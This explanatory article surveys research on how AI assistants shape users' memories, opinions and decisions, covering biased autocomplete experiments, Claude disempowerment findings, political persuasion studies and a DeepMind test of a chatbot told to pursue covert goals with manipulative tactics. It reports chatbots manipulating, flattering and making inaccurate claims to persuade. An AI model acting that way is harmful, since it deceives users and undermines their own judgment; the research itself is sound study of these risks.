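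The most striking result is that people did worse than a coin toss when they had put an AI idea into their own words, crediting themselves with the idea about 62% of the time. Among the sentences they had written themselves, they attributed the idea to AI 37.7% of the time when it had come from AI and 7.6% of the time when it was their own. Among the sentences the AI had written, they attributed the idea to AI 79.3% of the time when it had come from AI and 36.0% of the time when it was their own. Who had written the sentence therefore affected their answers about as much as who had come up with the idea.

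Psychologists explain such errors by arguing that people work out where an idea came from rather than storing its source as a label with the memory. They use clues such as how much detail they recall and whether they remember the effort of thinking. Writing a sentence about a borrowed idea takes effort, and remembering that effort can later make the idea seem like their own. The test made the problem worse by showing people the sentences but not the original keywords. This left them with fewer clues about whose ideas they were, which may be why they were better at remembering who wrote the sentences.

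This also helps explain why people did worst in the mixed workflows. Someone who assumed that an idea came from the same source as its sentence would be right about every idea in the two consistent workflows and wrong about every idea in the two mixed ones. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that people who rely on memory should complete a task either entirely alone or entirely with AI. But the high score for working entirely with AI may partly reflect this assumption, in which case following the advice would improve people's answers about sources more than their memory of them.

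Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a model that separates remembering from guessing. When people recognised an item, they remembered the source of the idea about 39% of the time and the source of the sentence about 62%. When they had to guess, they tended to credit themselves with the ideas and the AI with the sentences.

People's confidence dropped little where they made more of these errors. When they had done everything alone, they identified the source of an idea correctly 92.4% of the time, and their average confidence was 85 out of 100. When they had written up an AI idea, their accuracy fell to 37.7% but their confidence only fell to 80, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. They also overestimated their overall performance, on average by a factor of 1.12 for ideas and 1.06 for sentences. A person who got 70% of the ideas right would typically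 have guessed about 78%.

The task was artificial, which probably limits how well the results apply to everyday use. People may remember advice about their own family better than keywords about plastic waste, and outside the experiment they can often look up the conversation. Some participants also used clues in the text, such as American spelling, so the scores don't measure memory alone. Still, the result casts doubt on whether Nadia would be safer putting the assistant's suggestions into her own words. People who did that in this experiment were the most likely to forget that the idea had come from AI. Other experiments on co-writing test whether people also come to agree with such ideas.

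### Handing over judgments and actions

People also ask assistants what to believe about their relatives and what to do about them. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has studied such requests in real conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which an assistant can leave a person "disempowered":

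- **Reality distortion:** the person comes to believe something false. The assistant assures Nadia that her brother is certainly lying about his debts, when neither of them can know.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the person adopts a moral judgment that doesn't reflect their own values. She asks whether she is a bad sister and accepts the assistant's verdict.
- **Action distortion:** the person acts against their own values. She sends a refusal that is colder than she would want to be.

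A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for each distortion. They compare this to a visit to the doctor. Doctors control access to medicines and shape what patients understand about their health, so they always have the potential to disempower patients. That potential becomes actual if the doctor doesn't do what the patient would consider best. The researchers counted a distortion as actual only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

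Severe potential was rare. Its most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in personal conversations. It appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The researchers found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%, but no signs of actual value judgment distortion.

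The most common form of potential action distortion was complete scripting, in which the assistant supplied ready-made text for a personal matter. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and even specified the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. Users apparently sent these messages with little or no change and came back for the next one. In about 50 cases, users sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

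These users felt in control enough to press send, but disowned the message afterwards. Their regret may show that the message never reflected their values. But many of these messages had ended in rejection or a quarrel, and blaming the assistant is a convenient excuse. Users whose messages were well received would have had little reason to come back and say the words weren't really theirs. The study therefore can't show what share of people recognise a message as inauthentic. By contrast, most users who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them.

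Users seem to like many of these conversations at first. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs, often including regret, of actual value judgment or action distortion. But it was still above average when there were signs of actual reality distortion, perhaps because those users hadn't noticed anything wrong.

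The ratings don't prove that people prefer to be disempowered, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Some may have wanted to defer to the assistant, and others may have enjoyed its sycophancy (excessive agreement). Either way, training an assistant on such ratings could reward behaviour that users later regret.

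The study has other limits. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they missed anything users did or realised afterwards, and they think the true rate of actual distortion is probably higher than they found. They covered only Claude users, who may differ from people who use other assistants. Claude also did the rating, using a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this would count "mild" and "moderate" as agreement. Actual action distortion is so rare that wrongly flagging just one harmless conversation in 10,000 could account for more than half of the cases found.

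### Approving what the assistant chose

Users can at least compare a message an assistant drafts with what they meant to say, but when it makes a choice for them, they may see only the result. Suppose Nadia asks an assistant to find a lender. It compares twelve and asks her to approve one. She can still say no, but she can't tell whether it ruled out a cheaper lender for a good reason or because another company pays to be mentioned.

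People seem to feel much less agency when they approve or choose a result than when they shape it. In the postcard experiment, choosing from three finished texts made participants feel no more in control than receiving only one, but editing a draft did make them feel more in control. One person surveyed by Wei and colleagues said, "I reviewed, I looked, I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Others felt more ownership after rejecting a bad suggestion, because disagreeing with it helped them work out what they wanted. A person who clicks "confirm" may therefore be formally responsible for a decision that never feels like theirs.

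This evidence comes mostly from writing tasks, and purchases may be different. A person who approves a flight within their budget may feel fully in charge without having seen the alternatives. Zindulka and colleagues expect people to remember even less of a process in which the AI makes the final decisions, but they didn't test this.

Negotiation adds another problem because the assistant also makes claims to someone else. If it persuades Nadia's landlord to lower the rent by hinting that she is about to lose her job, she may approve the new rent without knowing about the lie, and she might prefer not to know. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis and colleagues gave people tasks in which they could earn more by cheating, such as reporting the result of a die roll for money. People asked for more cheating when they could give a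 machine a broad goal, such as maximising profit, than when they had to tell it exactly what to report. Machines also carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did.

The machine did not manipulate its user in those experiments. The results suggest that people sometimes welcome feeling that a decision was less their own, because it lets them profit from dishonesty without explicitly asking for it. Someone who says "the assistant did it" may have chosen to leave the decision to the assistant.

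Delegation can also be harmless. Sharma and colleagues distinguish deferring to an assistant from being disempowered by it, based on whether the person ends up with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't fit their values. If Nadia hates comparing interest rates and the assistant follows her priorities, she loses little by letting it choose.

### Secretaries, templates and advisers

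People have long sent letters their secretaries wrote, copied condolences from templates and made decisions on a lawyer's advice. Few would say they lost their sense of self by doing so, so it is fair to ask what AI changes.

Taking credit for someone else's words is not new. In a second experiment with 96 people, Draxler and colleagues presented postcards as the work of either an AI or a human ghostwriter named Sasha, although GPT-3 had written them all. Participants thought the text belonged to the ghostwriter more when they believed the ghostwriter was human, so the gap between who they felt owned the text and who they named as its author was larger for Sasha than for the AI. People also forgot where ideas came from before AI. Zindulka and colleagues cite older research in which people unknowingly claimed others' ideas after brainstorming together. People who direct someone else's work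 can still feel it is their own, as did the survey respondent who compared using AI to directing a human paralegal.

One difference is that a secretary also remembers who wrote what and can object to a letter that seems out of character. Doctors and lawyers have professional duties towards the people they advise, while a company can design an AI assistant to serve its advertisers as well as its users. Human advisers can have conflicts of interest too, so this difference depends more on rules and business models than on the technology.

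Nadia would also recognise a template refusal as stock, because it wouldn't mention her brother's message or sound like her. An AI assistant can write one that does both, which removes clues she might later use to tell its words from her own. Zhang, Villa and El Ali (2026) extend this to speech in *Is it Me?*, which describes a virtual-reality prototype that rewords what a user says and speaks the new version in a clone of the user's voice. They have not yet tested how users experience it.

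AI assistants are also available more often than human helpers. Few people ever had a secretary to write each text message to a new boyfriend, or an adviser they could consult a hundred times in one conversation. So even if an assistant influences each message no more than a friend would, it can influence many more messages.

AI usually leaves a written record, which is a clear advantage over human helpers. Two friends who disagree about whose idea something was have only their memories, but Nadia could search her chat history and find that the assistant had suggested the lending app. She would search only if she doubted her memory, though, and the participants in the memory experiment were about as sure of their wrong answers about such ideas as of their right ones.

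## Can a writing assistant change its user's opinions unnoticed?

People can forget that an idea came from an assistant without ever having believed the idea. To find out whether people also come to agree with an assistant's ideas, researchers have studied autocomplete, the feature in email programs and word processors that suggests the next words or sentences as someone types. Autocomplete involves no open argument, so users have little reason to think anyone is trying to persuade them.

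### How suggestions come to favour one side

Suppose Nadia is writing a post about whether relatives should lend each other money. She types "I think family loans" and pauses. The software sends her words to a language model, which predicts a plausible continuation, and shows it in grey after her cursor. She can press tab to accept it, ask for another or keep typing.

Whoever runs the software can slant these continuations with an instruction that Nadia never sees. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) put a hidden line above the user's text, asking GPT-3 to explain either why social media is good for society or why it is bad. The model still tended to follow users who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers added another hidden instruction just before the user's latest sentence.

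Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the model then suggested supported the intended view. When the user had already begun the sentence, only 62% of the completions did. A biased assistant therefore still follows what its user has written some of the time, which may make the bias harder to notice.

The suggestions also came when they could easily affect what people wrote. They appeared about a second and a half after the user stopped typing, and people often pause to decide what to say next. The text appeared letter by letter, as if a co-writer were typing it.

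### The 2023 experiment

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided, a third had an assistant that favoured social media and a third had one that criticised it. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as those who wrote unaided. Those who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant most, so convenience explains part of the difference, but people who spent four to six minutes also followed it.

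Their stated opinions also shifted, but less. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The two assistants shifted opinions by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small effects.

The researchers didn't ask for opinions beforehand, in case people felt committed to their first answer. They asked at the end what participants had thought before the discussion, and the assistants had affected these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. If people remember their old opinion as closer to their new one, they have less reason to feel that anything has changed.

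### The 2026 experiments

Several of the same researchers then ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total, and registered their plans in advance. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports the results in *Science Advances*. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments for the psychology news site PsyPost in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

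In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. The survey afterwards included unrelated topics to disguise its purpose. On a five-point scale, the assisted group ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than the control group. A half-point shift is equivalent to half the group moving one step, for example from "not sure" towards "yes", while the rest don't move.

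The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of assisted participants who accepted none of the suggested words. This group was not randomly selected, so comparing it with the control group is less reliable than the main comparison. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none probably started further from the assistant's view, which would make a shift harder to detect.

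The second experiment measured opinions weeks before the writing task. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Participants who used the assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its position, and the control group did not. This makes it unlikely that the groups had simply disagreed from the start.

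### The same arguments as a list

Another group in the standardised testing experiment wrote without autocomplete, after reading a static list of the arguments the AI had produced. Their opinions shifted less than those of people who got the arguments through autocomplete.

If the assistant had changed opinions only by giving people new information, the list should have worked about as well. Both groups wrote an essay, so writing alone can't explain the difference. It seems to matter that the suggestions appeared while people were writing and continued their sentences. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant influences people partly because they include its views in their own writing.

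The arguments themselves may also have persuaded some people. Attention could explain some of the difference too, since a sentence that appears where someone is typing is harder to ignore than a list.

### Who noticed?

After the 2023 experiment, participants said whether the assistant's suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Of those whose opinion the assistant had supported, 10% said the suggestions were not, compared with 30% of those whose opinion it had contradicted. More than half of the second group still thought the suggestions were balanced. People seem to notice bias mostly when they disagree with it, so an assistant that pushes someone further in a direction they already lean may be especially hard to notice.

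In the 2026 experiments, about three-quarters of assisted participants called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Dolan reports that most disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. In 2023, 34% of participants whose view the assistant supported said it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20% of those whose view it opposed.

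These figures are hard to interpret. Participants were asked whether the arguments were "reasonable and balanced", so someone who found them reasonable but one-sided had no good answer. The control groups had no assistant to rate, so the figures also don't show how often people would call an unbiased assistant biased.

Many of the people who denied being influenced may also have been right, because a group average doesn't show whose opinions changed. In the 2023 survey, the favourable assistant raised the share who called social media good by ten percentage points. A few people may have changed their minds a great deal, or nearly everyone may have shifted slightly.

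### Telling people about the bias

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected people to resist the assistant better if they knew it was biased. In the second experiment, they warned some participants of the bias before the task and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift in participants' opinions (Scientific American, *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*).

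Press accounts differ on the content of the warnings. Naaman and Dolan say that participants were told the assistant was biased, but Science News compares the message to ChatGPT's general notice that it can make mistakes. A general notice would be a much weaker test of whether warnings help. The experiment also divided 1,097 people among several groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Even so, the result raises a problem for Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's view that manipulation must be hidden. They reason that people can take account of influences they know about, but some participants knew about the bias and their opinions still shifted as much as the others' did. These participants may have been unable to correct for the bias because they didn't know how much it had affected them. Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings might work better if they appeared alongside the biased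 suggestions.

### Why would opinions move?

Psychologists have several explanations for how writing with an assistant could change someone's mind. The examples assume that Nadia's assistant argues against family loans.

| Explanation | How it would work on Nadia |
|---|---|
| New information | A suggestion mentions a legal risk she hadn't known about |
| Following a norm | She assumes the suggestion is what a well-informed person would say |
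| Self-perception | She sees that she has written a critical post and concludes that she must be against family loans |
| Cognitive dissonance | She is uneasy about having written something she doubts, so she adjusts her opinion to match |
| Self-persuasion | She supports a suggested claim with a story about her brother and finds her own story convincing |
| Easier access | When the survey asks for her opinion, arguments against family loans come to mind first |

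In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied the writing process itself. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant, replaying each session on screen to help them remember it. The writers had often begun with their own experiences, but the suggestions interrupted them. One said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

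Many writers then stopped asking themselves what they thought and asked only whether they agreed with the suggestion. Some accepted text because it didn't contradict them, then added examples from their own lives. They felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. One writer denied being influenced because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions," but could choose only among the ideas the assistant offered.

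Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. Assisted writers took 31% of their text from the AI on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner, which suggests that reading suggestions used up much of the time they saved. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic roughly quadrupled the odds that the topic appeared in the essay. It also raised by 65% the odds that people wrote about the topic in their own words.

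Some of this correlation may arise because a model that continues someone's text will suggest more about addiction if the person is already writing about it. But each person was assigned an assistant at random, and users of the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, while users of the favourable one wrote more about connecting with people around the world. This helps explain how an assistant could influence people who never press the tab key to accept a suggestion.

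Norms probably matter less. Most participants in the 2023 study thought the assistant was knowledgeable, and only 15% of those it contradicted said it was not. But little in their comments suggested that they felt obliged to go along with it. If they had mainly been deferring to the assistant as an expert, a warning that it was biased should also have helped.

New information seems to explain some of the shift. One interviewee said they would never have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions. But the comparison with the static list shows that information doesn't explain all of it. Jakesch and colleagues also argue that good arguments should have won people over gradually, whereas the assistant affected their posts from the first sentence. This is weaker evidence, because accepting a suggestion changes a text immediately, whether or not the writer believes it.

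The data therefore favour explanations that involve people's own writing, along with easier access to one side's arguments. They can't yet separate self-persuasion from other explanations, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to do so. People who write against suggestions they dislike, as two of the interviewees did, might provide a test. Such writers should move away from the assistant's view if people infer their opinions from what they write, but might move towards it if its arguments simply come to mind more easily.

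### Assistants that nobody has tilted

In all three experiments, researchers deliberately biased the assistant, recruited participants online and measured opinions soon after a single session. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was probably temporary. They also pointed out that people use real assistants repeatedly, so even a weak bias might add up, but they didn't test this.

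Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an election. Autocomplete could do that only if the shift in opinion lasted until polling day and changed how people voted, and these experiments didn't measure either.

There is better evidence that ordinary assistants change what people write. Röttger and colleagues found that AI help made writers seem more politically extreme. They used Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, and did not instruct them to favour a side. Writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

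The exaggeration was also hard to remove. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not clearly reduce it. The exaggeration fell by more than half when several drafts were generated and software was used to pick the one likely to distort the writer's position least. But writers then preferred the AI text only 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% without this step. Companies that want people to like their assistants therefore have little incentive to fix the problem.

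Ordinary assistants may also make people sound less decided. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Essays that took neither side were nearly 70% more common with heavy AI use. But the participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and people without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. This would also help explain why the two studies differ. Röttger's writers gave the model a position, which it sharpened, while some heavy users in the happiness study may have let the chatbot choose one.

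Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models edit essays about self-driving cars that students had written before ChatGPT existed. One student had argued that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model instructed to correct only the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, reversing the student's argument. The models had also received expert feedback on the essays, which may explain some of their changes but is unlikely to explain this one.

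Neither study measured whether the writers' own opinions changed. Someone who approves a more extreme paragraph may just think it is well written, or may come to believe it, as the autocomplete experiments suggest. Naaman now asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea was his. The students had also written down their own thoughts first, so he would still need to check that the edited version reached the same conclusion.

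## How strongly can chatbots persuade, and by what means?

Autocomplete can change opinions without appearing to argue for anything, while a chatbot can also argue openly, answer objections and continue for as long as the user keeps replying. Researchers have measured how much these conversations change people's opinions, mostly on political issues.

### The large political experiments

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

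The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points on average. GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 points and xAI's Grok 3 by 9.1. In the 500 conversations the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, based on the model and its instructions, the effect was 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

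In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and others tested chatbots on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to a summary by Akbulut and colleagues, the chatbots persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

Chatbots can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report that conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most, so a change in someone's stated opinion is a poor guide to what they will do.

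### Facts mattered more than personal data

Tailoring arguments to each user, a common fear about chatbots, added only 0.43 points on average to their persuasive effect in tests by Hackenburg and colleagues, and never more than one point. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it. In later versions of the test, the models or their training also drew on details such as age, gender and political party.

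This measures only the value of extra data, because every chatbot in the experiment could already respond to what the participant typed, which is a kind of personalisation. Other researchers have found larger effects. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and others in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, and suggest that the two teams may have defined personalisation differently.

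The choice of strategy made more difference. The 2025 experiments compared eight instructions, including to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, and to use "deep canvassing", which means drawing out someone's views at length before arguing. The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing moved opinions less than that basic instruction.

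To see why, the researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Differences in information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation between conditions, and for 75% among models that AI companies had trained themselves. However, the researchers did not directly control the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts may change a conversation in other ways.

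Training can also make a model more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind, then had the chatbot send the highest-scoring of at least 12 replies. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. By comparison, they estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points. A campaign or company could therefore get most of the effect without the largest model.

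### The cost in accuracy

A fact-checking model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings generally agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conversations, the models made an average of 22.1 claims, about 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations. That works out to between six and seven false or misleading claims per conversation, compared with about one.

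False claims do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims helped after accounting for the total number of claims. A model that has to keep producing evidence may run short of good evidence. The lack of added persuasion is only partly reassuring, because false claims can still misinform listeners.

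### AI against expert persuaders

The same emphasis on information seems to explain why chatbots are now more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations. In the preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first posted in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with five groups of human persuaders on ten British policy issues. Most of the humans could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

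| Persuader | Preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | Helped choose the issues; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About eight more hours studying the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

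All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. During coaching, they could practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked and read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they wrote more and used more facts, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. In the first two studies, no human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

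The AI lost its advantage and only tied with the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly human message length and speed. It normally answered in under a second with messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, fell almost twice as far as their ratings of how well it understood them.

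This supports the information explanation, but the restriction changed message length, delay and number of claims all at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. The experiment's rules also kept the humans from pasting in prepared text or starting to type while they waited for a reply, both of which a campaign worker could do. And everyone was a stranger to the person they were persuading. Nobody has compared a chatbot with someone who can draw on a shared history, such as a brother asking for a loan.

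In a final experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers raised it by about 7p.

Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and the researchers did not ask them to guess, so the study does not test whether people recognise AI persuasion. But it suggests that people are bad at recognising false claims. The share of claims that were inaccurate varied greatly between persuaders, but it was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with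 inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

### When the chatbot has instructions to manipulate

Those experiments measured how well chatbots persuade, whatever means they use. In the Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative tactics. Their 10,101 participants gave an opinion on a question in one of three domains, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or flipped over information cards.

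- **Public policy:** participants considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group.
- **Finance:** they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser, and invest a small real bonus in their chosen strategy.
- **Health:** they compared two supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. They could ask to see a health adviser, and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

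The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end. In one version, they gave the model a covert goal, such as winning support for the risky fund, and told it not to deceive anyone. In the other, they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics. The table shows what share of the participants who initially leaned the other way changed sides, and what share of all participants committed money.

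| Domain and outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbot had its largest effects in finance. Participants there were also much more likely to strengthen a view they already held after talking to either version of the chatbot (42% and 49%) than after reading the cards (17%). On policy, the chatbot changed more minds and won more petition signatures than the cards did, but the difference in donations could have been due to chance. In health, the version with only a covert goal did no better than the cards, and was worse than them at strengthening existing preferences.

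Some of these differences may have little to do with manipulation. Talking through an investment may help people understand it better than reading a card about it. The health cards were written as customer reviews, which may have been unusually convincing. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable, perhaps because the model's safety training limits what it says about medicine.

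Results from one country did not carry over well to another, and changes in belief again did not match changes in behaviour. Participants in India were more likely than those in the United States and the United Kingdom to commit themselves or their money on policy and health, even though their existing views strengthened less.

### Why more tactics did not mean more success

Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, blaming or maligning another group, casting doubt on other sources of information, making people doubt their own perceptions, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. In the policy conversations, at least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. The second figure is arguably more worrying, because nobody had asked the model to manipulate people.

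More than tripling the rate of manipulative replies made no significant difference to what participants believed or did about policy. On health, the version told to manipulate changed more minds than the other, but the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so we can't tell from the health result whether the tactics were responsible.

Some tactics may backfire. Participants were less likely to end up agreeing when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. People may resent a guilt trip, but the model may also have turned to guilt because a participant was already resisting. The researchers treat these correlations as exploratory.

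Another possibility is that both versions persuaded people mainly with one-sided arguments, so the added pressure had little further effect. This would fit the evidence on information density.

The counts are uncertain. An AI judge identified the tactics, and it was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human labellers only 57% of the time on a set of harder ones. Whether "thousands of families will suffer" is a fair warning or an appeal to fear depends on the facts and on who is judging.

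Participants also rated whether the chatbot had given them "a balanced and objective perspective", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings.

| Domain | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 3.70 | 3.50 |
| Finance | 3.56 | 3.47 |
| Health | 2.48 | 2.64 |

In policy and finance, people leaned towards rating a deliberately one-sided chatbot as balanced, and a large increase in manipulative replies lowered the balance rating in policy by only 0.2. Participants were more critical in health, where the chatbot was least successful. They may have resisted it because they noticed the bias, or they may have found the conversation dull and rated the chatbot lower on everything. Nobody rated a neutral chatbot, so the scores can't show how much of the bias people detected.

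### Nudges in conversation

An assistant can also nudge people, in at least four ways.

| Nudge | What the assistant does | Nadia's case |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Makes one option the easiest to take | It has a refusal ready to send, but she would have to ask for an acceptance |
| Order | Puts one option where people will see it first | The lending app heads a list of three |
| Framing | Describes the same fact in a more or less attractive way | It gives the app's charge as £2 a day instead of £60 a month |
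| Omission | Leaves out an option or a drawback | It never mentions that her brother's bank might lend to him |

Two finance cards in the DeepMind study illustrate framing by presenting the same feature of a fund of large companies as a strength and as a weakness. One described the fund as a "slow and steady" investment, while the other described it as probably "too boring" for anyone hoping to become rich.

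The study also used omission in every condition, because the cards were as one-sided as the chatbot. Among people who initially leaned the other way, between 31% and 46% changed sides after reading only the cards. Nobody received a balanced set, so it is unclear how many would have changed sides anyway. The study therefore measured what a chatbot adds to one-sided text, and probably underestimates the chatbot's effect compared with balanced information.

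None of these experiments varied the default, the order or the wording separately, so they can't show how strong each nudge is in a conversation. Omission may work well because a chatbot's list of three products looks complete, whereas a shopper on a website can scroll down and see forty more. Nadia would probably ask what else is available if she suspected that something was missing.

Even an honest assistant has to nudge users. To give a readable answer about lenders, it must mention one first and leave most of them out.

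### Would it work outside an experiment?

Researchers paid these people to pay attention. In the comparison with experts, conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would spend that long discussing rail policy with a campaign's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues accept this limitation, and add that for mass persuasion, the number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. Participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee. They stayed for seven on average, but they had already agreed to take part in a study.

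The objection is weaker for an assistant people already use. Nadia doesn't need persuading to start the conversation, because she has a question she wants answered.

Paid participants might also claim to have changed their minds, when they haven't, to please the researchers. The donations are evidence against this, since people gave up money they could have kept. So is the fact that some of the change lasted for months, after most people would have forgotten what the researchers seemed to want.

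Most of the effect did not last. In September 2026, the researchers went back to 2,782 people who had discussed policy with an AI or a human, in most cases about ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. One conversation therefore seems unlikely to change someone's politics permanently. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but researchers have yet to test this. A short-lived effect can still be enough to change some decisions, such as whether Nadia agrees tonight to the loan for her brother.

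Competing messages should weaken the effect further. These experiments presented only one side's arguments, while in an election both parties can use chatbots, and voters also hear from friends and the news. This argument applies less to private advice than to politics, because rival lenders can advertise to Nadia but can't correct the assistant during her conversation with it.

### Persuasion by true facts

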